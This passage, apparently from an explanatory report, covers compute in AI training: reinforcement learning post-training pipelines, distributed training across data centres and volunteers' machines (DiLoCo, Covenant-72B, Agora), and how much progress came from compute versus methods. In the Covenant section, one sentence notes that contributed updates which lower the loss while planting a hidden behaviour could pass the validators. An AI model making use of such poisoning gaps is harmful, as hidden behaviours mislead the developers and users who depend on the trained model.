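2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so right answers get +1.5 and wrong ones −0.5. It then rescales these scores.
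4. The other 16 GPUs compute a gradient that makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in the rest less likely. A limited probability ratio corrects for outdated parameters, much as in IMPALA.
5. The learning GPUs update the parameters and send them to the other 64.

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Choosing problems that the model solves only some of the time therefore saves a lot of computation.

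### Where the time goes

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute into three parts:

total = generating attempts + updating the model + computing rewards

Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the total arithmetic if the learners use every token once and a simple program gives the rewards. But *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale*, a page advertising Fireworks AI's service for generating attempts, reports that generation takes 70% to 80% of the time when it alternates with training. If both figures hold, the chips do useful arithmetic about a ninth as fast during generation as during training.

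Generation is slow because a model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the parameters from memory while doing little arithmetic. In a synchronous system, every update must also wait for the longest answer to finish. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining.

Running generation and training at the same time removes much of the waiting. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) gives an overall speed-up of about two times. In the system that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the generating GPUs switch to new parameters in the middle of an answer, and the learners pause if they get more than eight updates ahead. The delay that slowed OpenAI Five was much longer, at eight versions, which covered 256 updates.

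Small numerical differences can also distort the ratios, because the programs for generating and training may assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Khatri and colleagues computed the last layer in 32-bit numbers in both programs, which raised the estimated best achievable success rate of one method from 52% to 61%. For mixture-of-experts models, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes recording which experts processed each token during generation and using the same ones in training.

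Most of the machines still produce attempts:

| System | Producing attempts | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 5,000 TPUs | 64 newer TPUs |
| IMPALA's fastest test, 2018 | 500 CPUs | 1 GPU |
| Khatri and colleagues, 2025 | 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
| Instella-MoE, 2026 | 16 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Beam, 2026 | 8,576 GPUs | 1,920 GPUs |

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success rates rise with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

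R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems kept out of training, R₀ the rate at the start, A the ceiling and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. At C_mid the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. One of their comparisons gave a B of about 2 for their best method, which implies:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
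|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

They tested the curve on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. The curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law of the kind used for pretraining predicted 100%.

The performance ceiling depends on both the method and the model. Some methods that do well early have lower ceilings. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so reinforcement learning does not replace a good pretrained model.

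It is harder to tell whether frontier models are near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute brings the same gain, also fits very well, because the plateau usually appears only late. Both laws predicted results in mathematics very reliably at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable in coding and planning. The 100,000-hour test also only doubled the compute, whereas pretraining laws had guided runs about 200 times as large as the experiments behind them.

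The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* questions the returns to reinforcement learning, partly because it provides so little feedback per token. Pretraining gives the model a correct answer for every token, while a reinforcement learning attempt of 14,000 tokens may yield only one right-or-wrong signal. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the evidence is thin and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Neither argument establishes how large the returns are at the frontier.

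### The share of training compute

DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

Six months after R1, xAI described a much larger effort in *Grok 4* (2025). The company said it had used its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the comparison was with Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times as much compute as any rival model. None of these statements gives a total in FLOP, but "at pretraining scale" suggests that Grok 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning used about the same amount of compute.

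Disclosures from 2026 are consistent with this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used more compute after pretraining than during it, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026). To train Beam with reinforcement learning, Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that performance showed no sign of a plateau. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that was 7.1 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, the two stages would have used similar amounts of arithmetic.

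As compute budgets grow, it may also be best to devote a larger share of them to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. When total compute was small, more pretraining helped most, because reinforcement learning worked poorly on a weak model. The percentages may not apply to frontier models, which are far larger.

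### INTELLECT-2: attempts from volunteers' machines

The company Prime Intellect tested how far apart the two groups of machines can be. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, had volunteers around the world produce attempts over the internet while one trusted cluster did the learning. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. Its timing, when the model aimed for shorter answers, was as follows:

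| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending 62 GB of new parameters to all the volunteers | 14 minutes |
| Collecting and checking enough answers after that | 22 minutes |
| Training on one round | 22 minutes |

Turning new parameters into a checked set of answers took 36 minutes. The learners rarely had to wait, because they used answers from parameters two or more rounds old and could train on these in the meantime. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

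Volunteers could also cheat, for example by running a smaller model, so their software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine could check this fingerprint up to 100 times as fast as the volunteer had generated the answer. The system also assigned the problems so that volunteers could not pick easy ones.

The volunteers' side used about 4.5 times as much compute as the learning side, partly because the team discarded problems on which every answer scored the same. The model improved only slightly. It scored 78.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6% for the model it started from, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is therefore better evidence that models can be trained this way than that the training produces worthwhile gains.

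### Generating in several regions

Commercial developers adopted the same arrangement in 2026. For Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and generated attempts at tasks in clusters across the United States and Europe. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending new parameters to these clusters through shared storage after every training step.

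Sending every parameter with each update would be slow, but few of them change, so only the changes need to be sent. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB and the average change is 20.3 GiB. At the average speed of INTELLECT-2's transfers, the full checkpoint would take about four hours to send and the change about five minutes. Baseten, which also runs models for customers, compressed an update to GLM-5.3 from 717 GiB to 1.55 GiB. Both companies sell this kind of service, but simple arithmetic makes such savings plausible.

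Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7. With the Adam optimiser, a typical update changes a parameter by roughly that much. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in a common 16-bit format are about 0.00012 apart, so a parameter of that size needs some 240 updates in the same direction to move from one value to the next. The learners keep the small changes in their 32-bit copy, while most of the 16-bit numbers they send stay the same.

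### What still has to sit in one cluster

The machines that train the model still exchange gradients at every update, and a large model has to be split among them. Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks scales frontier model training* describes a set-up that needs 64 GPUs to train all of Kimi K2.5's parameters. Training for the largest models combines pipeline, context and expert parallelism with sharded parameters. Jiang (2026) therefore recommends in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* keeping training on a fast network and generating attempts wherever GPUs are available.

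Each copy of the model that generates attempts also needs fast links among its own chips. In the Instella-MoE run, one copy occupied eight GPUs. The copies do not have to communicate with one another, so a developer can place them in different buildings or countries.

Some developers still keep the learning and generating GPUs close together. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pools of GPUs that share a fast network and send parameters directly from one GPU's memory to another's. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), the two groups exchange parameters inside one cluster. Only the virtual desktops on which the model practises are remote, and its attempts travel over a relay.

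## 2016 to 2026: Training across distant sites and over the internet

Machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning can work almost anywhere, but the machines that train the model have to keep exchanging gradients. A company with several data centres can join them with fast fibre and train much as it would in one building. People who pool their own machines over ordinary internet connections have roughly a thousandth of the bandwidth, so they need algorithms that exchange far less data. Both kinds of project are called distributed training, so they are easy to confuse.

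### One company, several data centres

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUs in several data centres in 2023. Its technical report describes ordinary synchronous training, with model parallelism inside each group of 4,096 chips and data parallelism between groups. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once, but gave few details. Later that year Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS, network equipment for joining distant data centres, and Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

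*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but since Llama 4 has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. The GPUs in a building could together send three to eight times as much data as the links to other buildings can carry. Meta therefore uses those links only for data parallelism, and they carry just 11.3% of the traffic.

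Meta expects future runs to include sites more than 200 km apart, where messages take up to several milliseconds. To prepare, it tested small clusters joined by up to 500 km of fibre on spools. The best way to divide a model between sites depended on the model's design.

Li and colleagues compared data parallelism and pipeline parallelism between sites, using links that carried a sixteenth of what the GPUs could send. For an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model, data parallelism was 28% faster, because a pipeline has to send activations for every micro-batch. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, the pipeline was 49% faster, because extra experts add parameters that data parallelism has to synchronise but don't add activations for a pipeline to send.

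The ScaleAcross Explorer software searches for the fastest combination of layout, schedule and network settings. Its developers report speed-ups of up to 65% over Meta's production configuration and up to 38% over the best earlier method. These are the best cases from a range of small tests and simulations, so a typical large run would probably gain less.

Meta considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because approximations would make models harder to tune and debug. People without dedicated fibre have to use approximations.

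### Why an ordinary connection is too slow

The 280 GB that each worker sends to synchronise a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 6 seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a cluster. Over an internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, it takes

280 GB / 0.125 GB per second = 2,240 seconds ≈ 37 minutes

A run of 100,000 updates would spend seven years on these exchanges alone.

### From federated averaging to DiLoCo

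The remedy is to exchange results less often. In 2016 McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed federated averaging, a form of federated learning in which each phone updates its copy of the model several times before a server averages the parameters.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this to language models and data centres. DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training, and each round has four steps:

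1. Every site starts from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone for about 500 updates on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.

The second optimiser uses a type of momentum called Nesterov momentum. If Δ is the average difference, v the accumulated movement, μ the momentum and η the learning rate, one common form is

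v_new = μv + Δ

θ_new = θ_start − η(Δ + μv_new)

The table follows one parameter at two sites, with η = 1 and μ = 0.5:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value at the start | 10 | 5.5 |
| Site A after training alone | 8 | 5 |
| Site B after training alone | 6 | 4 |
| Average difference, Δ | 3 | 1 |
| Accumulated movement, v | 3 | 2.5 |
| New shared value | 5.5 | 3.25 |

Plain averaging would give 7 after the first round and 4.5 after the second. Momentum moves the parameter further because both sites keep changing it in the same direction. In the DiLoCo tests, plain averaging performed poorly.

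The 37-minute exchange adds much less delay when sites make 500 updates between exchanges. If each update takes 16 seconds, a site trains for 2.2 hours between exchanges, so the exchanges lengthen the run by 28%.

### How well DiLoCo trains

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters. All the runs in the table continued from the same partly trained model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

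| Method | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchanging gradients at every update | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 updates | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many updates | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism with the same compute. However, the team tuned DiLoCo's second optimiser but did not tune the ordinary training settings, so the data-parallel run may have performed worse than it could have.

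Waiting 1,000 updates between exchanges instead of 50 raised the perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving the sites different kinds of text made little difference to the final result. But adding workers soon brought little benefit. Using 64 workers instead of 8 took eight times as much compute and lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Google's later scaling-law study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), found that well-tuned DiLoCo improved predictably with model size, and improved more than data parallelism did. Tuning seems to matter, because *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found that DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism, and further training on conversations and tasks did not close the gap.

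In 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that approved participants supplied up to 14 servers with 112 H100s in total, and that the software compressed the data the servers exchanged to 8-bit numbers. The run showed that the method works over the internet, but the model was weak even by 2023 standards. It scored 32.7% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 41.7% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text.

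### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every site still waits for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes how Google removes that wait. Groups of chips called learners train continuously, while a central program on ordinary processors keeps the shared parameters. The model is split into 24 fragments, and the learners exchange one at each update. An earlier version, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), introduced sending the model piece by piece in the background.

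The central program needs only one learner to report before it updates a fragment, but it uses any spare time to wait for others. This short wait turned out to be essential when the team mixed two generations of TPU in one run:

| Rule for updating a fragment | Useful chip time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Update as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
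| Update after one reports and a short wait | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The learners' changes to the model point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight changes is only about 1/√8, or 35%, as long as each one. The team therefore averaged the changes' lengths and directions separately for most of the model. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%.

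Google announced the system in April 2026 with several striking comparisons, which Douillard (2026) presents in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. They come from different experiments:

| | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centres | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Useful chip time under heavy failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
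| Average accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained Gemma 4 models |

Sending one fragment at a time cuts the traffic 24-fold, and compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 cuts it another fourfold. The rest of the bandwidth saving comes from letting each transfer run longer in the background.

The 27% describes a cluster that stops completely at every failure. Google already has software that lets data-parallel training continue without the failed chips, and the same simulation gives that method 58%, which makes it the fairer comparison. The advantage also depends heavily on the number of chips:

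| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, all chips stop | Data parallelism, healthy chips continue | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. The Llama 3 run had one unexpected stop for every 5.8 years of GPU time. At that rate, a cluster would need about 870,000 GPUs to fail as often as even the simulated cluster of 150,000 chips. However, the simulated clusters regroup within tens of seconds, while Meta's conventional restarts took up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs.

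The accuracies come from models Google actually trained, and they closely match the paper's averages for a 5-billion-parameter model. In a test without failures, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% on text and 55.3% on images, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for data parallelism. Any loss of quality therefore seems small at this size. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

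Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same connections. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody planning a large data-parallel run would give it so little bandwidth. Still, the run shows that a company could use spare chips wherever it has them, without building a special network.

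### Covenant-72B: anyone with a large enough server

INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone with a server of at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could help train Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues describe the training run as the largest such run up to then.

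Each server held the whole model and made 30 updates between exchanges. It then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

This makes the message 146 times smaller. For the whole model, a server uploaded about 2 GB instead of 288 GB, which takes 16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. The server kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its changes in the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

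The table compares the result with two other internet-trained models and two trained on conventional clusters. Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model whose training was still under way, and K2 comes from the open-research project LLM360.

| Model | Trained | Trillions of tokens | MMLU exam questions | HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Over the internet | 1 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
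| Consilience, 40 billion | Over the internet | 1.2 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2, 65 billion | In one cluster | 1.4 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | In one cluster | 2 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as a good model from 2023. Its training data differed from that of the models it is compared with, and the last part of its training included many examples of instructions and answers, which may have raised its exam score. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it makes a large loss in performance unlikely.

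### Agora: a model that no participant holds

Few people own a server with eight B200s. Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, divides the model into pipeline stages so that people can contribute with a single consumer graphics card. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in May and June 2026 that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 330 machines from outside contributors.

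Pipelines normally need better connections than this. Each token leaves a stage as 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens amounts to 671 megabits, which takes more than 3 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis therefore restricted the model's design. Everything its layers add to a token's 5,120 numbers has to be a combination of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. If X holds those additions and the columns of the matrix U are the patterns (at right angles to one another and of length 1), then

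sent: S = XU

rebuilt: SUᵀ = X

The sender transmits about 51 numbers per token, and the receiver recovers all 5,120 exactly. Sending a passage then takes about 0.03 seconds.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and their parameters drift apart between exchanges. Every 20 updates, the copies average 5% of their parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 updates. Training continues during the exchange, and the software adds the difference between the average and the submitted value to the current value rather than overwriting it. Suppose a machine submits a value of 5.0 and the average is 5.4. If training has meanwhile moved the machine's value to 5.1, the new value is 5.1 + (5.4 − 5.0) = 5.5.

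The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the peak speed of its chips, it was 63% as efficient as training a similar model on a cluster of H100s. The final loss was 2.41. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a conventional cluster, but the reference covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 updates. It also used the same compression and averaging method, so the comparison cannot show how much these affected the loss.

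The run depended partly on its organiser, Pluralis. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the total processing power, and its machines did all the averaging. It also operated several machines in each of the other stages.

### The distance to the frontier

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives the compute of the runs that did not report it:

| Run | Training compute, FLOP | Relative to Covenant-72B |
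|---|---|---|
| Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model, 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.06 |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, largest version, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 |
| Grok 4, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,050 |

Covenant-72B used slightly less compute than DeepMind's Chinchilla had four years earlier, and about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra probably used more than Grok 4, though OpenAI has not published its training compute. Training over the internet is therefore not yet a way to avoid regulators who look for large clusters.

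Agora had a much smaller pool of chips. Over 40 days, it averaged 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about as much as 22 H100s running at the per-chip speed of the Llama 3 run. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take almost 1,800 years.

Memory is one reason the gap is hard to close. In Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1, each participant had to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB, or about 11 servers of the kind Covenant required. Splitting the model as Agora does removes this requirement, but every passage then has to travel through a chain of strangers' machines. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models suit this approach better. Doubling a model's width quadruples the arithmetic at each stage but only doubles the data each stage has to send. However, a larger model may need more stages, and each adds a delay.

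Participants also come and go. Agora had 669 arrivals and 607 departures, though never many more than 60 outside machines at once. A new machine had to catch up for 500 updates, or about seven hours, before its work counted. In tests with a smaller model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed an averaging round. Pluralis therefore admitted only machines with at least 200 megabits per second of download bandwidth and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds, and removed those that repeatedly failed to complete averaging rounds.

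Adding volunteers would not be enough to solve the problem. In the 2023 test of DiLoCo, the gains from adding workers had almost disappeared by 64 workers, and the critical batch size limits how much text a model can usefully process between updates.

Strangers may also submit faulty or dishonest work. In the Covenant run, a validator measured the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying a participant's changes. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant who had copied someone else's work would usually show no greater improvement on the assigned text. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate. These checks catch laziness and crude sabotage, but they cover only some participants in each round, and changes that lower the loss while planting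 a hidden behaviour could pass.

Training over the internet also requires someone to pay for the chips. At $2 an hour, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would cost about $490 million. Covenant rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Pluralis hopes that contributors to future models will share the income from them, which is possible in principle if nobody can copy the complete model and run it elsewhere. The Pluralis run attracted far more machines than it could admit, but it did not test whether a model whose contributors share the income can earn enough to pay for its training.

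## How much of the progress came from compute

The largest training runs grew about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4 in 2025, from 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to an estimated 5 × 10^26. AI systems became far more capable over the same years, and developers often credit the compute. That can mean three different things:

- More compute was necessary: today's systems could not exist without it.
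- More compute was enough: the older methods would have produced similar systems if developers had simply used more chips.
- More compute was the largest contributor, ahead of better methods and better data.

Compute could have been necessary without being enough, and it could have contributed the most even if better methods were also indispensable.

### Separating compute from better methods

Developers usually changed the compute, the methods and the data at the same time, so comparing an old model with a new one cannot show which change mattered. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separated the effects statistically. They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023, measured on a few standard collections of text, and added time to the Chinchilla formula. In simplified form:

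L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and a and b measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. If a later model has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the fit attributes the difference to methods. It attributes differences in loss to compute when models from the same year differ in size or amount of text.

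Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of the prices of open models found a gain of about threefold.

Dividing the credit takes another step, because a new method may be worth more or less once the run is larger. Suppose these are the losses of four models:

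| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Large run | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The loss falls by 1.0 in total. Extra compute accounts for 0.8 of that if it comes before the new method and 0.6 if it comes after, so its average contribution is 0.7, or 70%. Ho and colleagues applied this averaging (the Shapley value, from game theory) to pairs of well-known models. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and methods for the rest.

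A rough calculation puts compute's share at the lower end. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and compute efficiency grows 2.8-fold, their product, often called effective compute, grows 14-fold. Compute accounts for 61% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Compounded over 11 years, that gives an efficiency gain of anywhere from 700-fold to about 90 million-fold. The range is wide partly because research teams prepared the test text in different ways, which makes their losses hard to compare. The method also can't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. And it assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, an assumption that later experiments contradict.

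### Improvements that pay off only in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which explained less than a 10-fold gain. From published results, they estimated that other innovations added less than another 10-fold, bringing the combined gain to under 100-fold.

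The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training runs. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one token at a time. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew. By extrapolating such differences to large runs, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

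A small difference in slope is enough to produce a large gain. Suppose an old method's loss falls as C^−0.04 and a new method's as C^−0.05, and both do equally well at some starting level of compute, C₀. To match the new method at compute C, the old one then needs more compute by a factor of

(C/C₀)^(0.05/0.04 − 1) = (C/C₀)^0.25

The new method saves a factor of 10 in compute at 10,000 times the starting scale and a factor of 100 at 100 million times, even though the method itself has not changed.

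Chinchilla's advice on model size follows the same pattern. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to compare the compute split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 with the best split. The last column shows how many times less compute the best split needs to reach the same loss.

| Training compute, FLOP | 2020 split | Best split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.85 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.1 times |
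| 10^22 | 42 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 9 billion parameters, 184 billion tokens | 2.2 times |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 7.8 times |

A team limited to 10^20 FLOP would hardly have noticed the improvement, but it helped a developer using 10^24 FLOP as much as a cluster nearly eight times as large would have.

Much of what Ho and colleagues counted as progress in methods therefore depended on growth in compute. The gains from compute also depended on better methods, because an LSTM would have wasted much of the extra compute. FLOP counts understate the transformer's advantage. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM must process them in order, so a transformer can use many more chips efficiently.

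### Better data or better models

In these estimates, "methods" includes the choice and filtering of training text. Patel and Han ran an experiment to separate the effects of data from those of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

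Loss could not be used to compare the models, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. The comparison instead used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models had reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, and simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

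Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain in six years. If the compute needed had halved every 8 months, the gain would have been 512-fold. Ho and colleagues used different tests and years, but the shortfall is what we would expect if much of the benefit of new methods doesn't appear in small runs.

The experiments were tiny by current standards. GPT-3 used more than 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of them, and Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main achievement was making large amounts of compute usable, by preventing unstable gradients, shortages of memory and bandwidth, and impractically slow training. Experiments on small models cannot measure this benefit, because small models rarely have these problems. The advantage of better data may also shrink in large models, which can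 do well with less selective text.

### Magic's fifty-fold claim

Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. The run took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3. A second run, with ten times as much compute, did better than every open pretrained model the company tested.

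Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token, which makes models with different tokens comparable. It used private code and recent research papers, removed text that overlapped with its own training data, and fitted a scaling law to its runs. The saving depended heavily on the test:

| Text to predict | Saving compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Saving compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
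|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times | 47 times |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 times | 35 times |
| Computer science papers | 120 times | 69 times |
| Mathematics papers | 21 times | 22 times |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 times | 15 times |

These are the company's own figures, from tests it designed. It also prioritized coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so a 50-fold saving in those areas does not mean the same saving for a general-purpose model.

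DeepSeek's aims may explain a little of the gap. It trained a model that uses 49 billion parameters per token on 33 trillion tokens, far more text than would minimize training compute, presumably so that the model would need less compute to run. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with about a third of the training compute. The formula describes ordinary models and DeepSeek's is a mixture of experts, so the factor of three is only a rough guide. Magic did not disclose the size of its own model, which may also have been trained on more text than is best by this measure.

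If Magic's claim is right, the link between compute and pretraining loss at any one moment is weaker, since two developers could differ 50-fold in the compute they need to reach the same loss. It is weaker evidence that compute has become unimportant. Magic credits its gains to tens of changes in model design, optimiser, training objective and data, and reports that many ideas that improve tiny models fail to improve large ones. It tests every proposed change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute to see whether the benefit holds as compute increases.

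### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026 the leading companies kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders had to work from open models and old papers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

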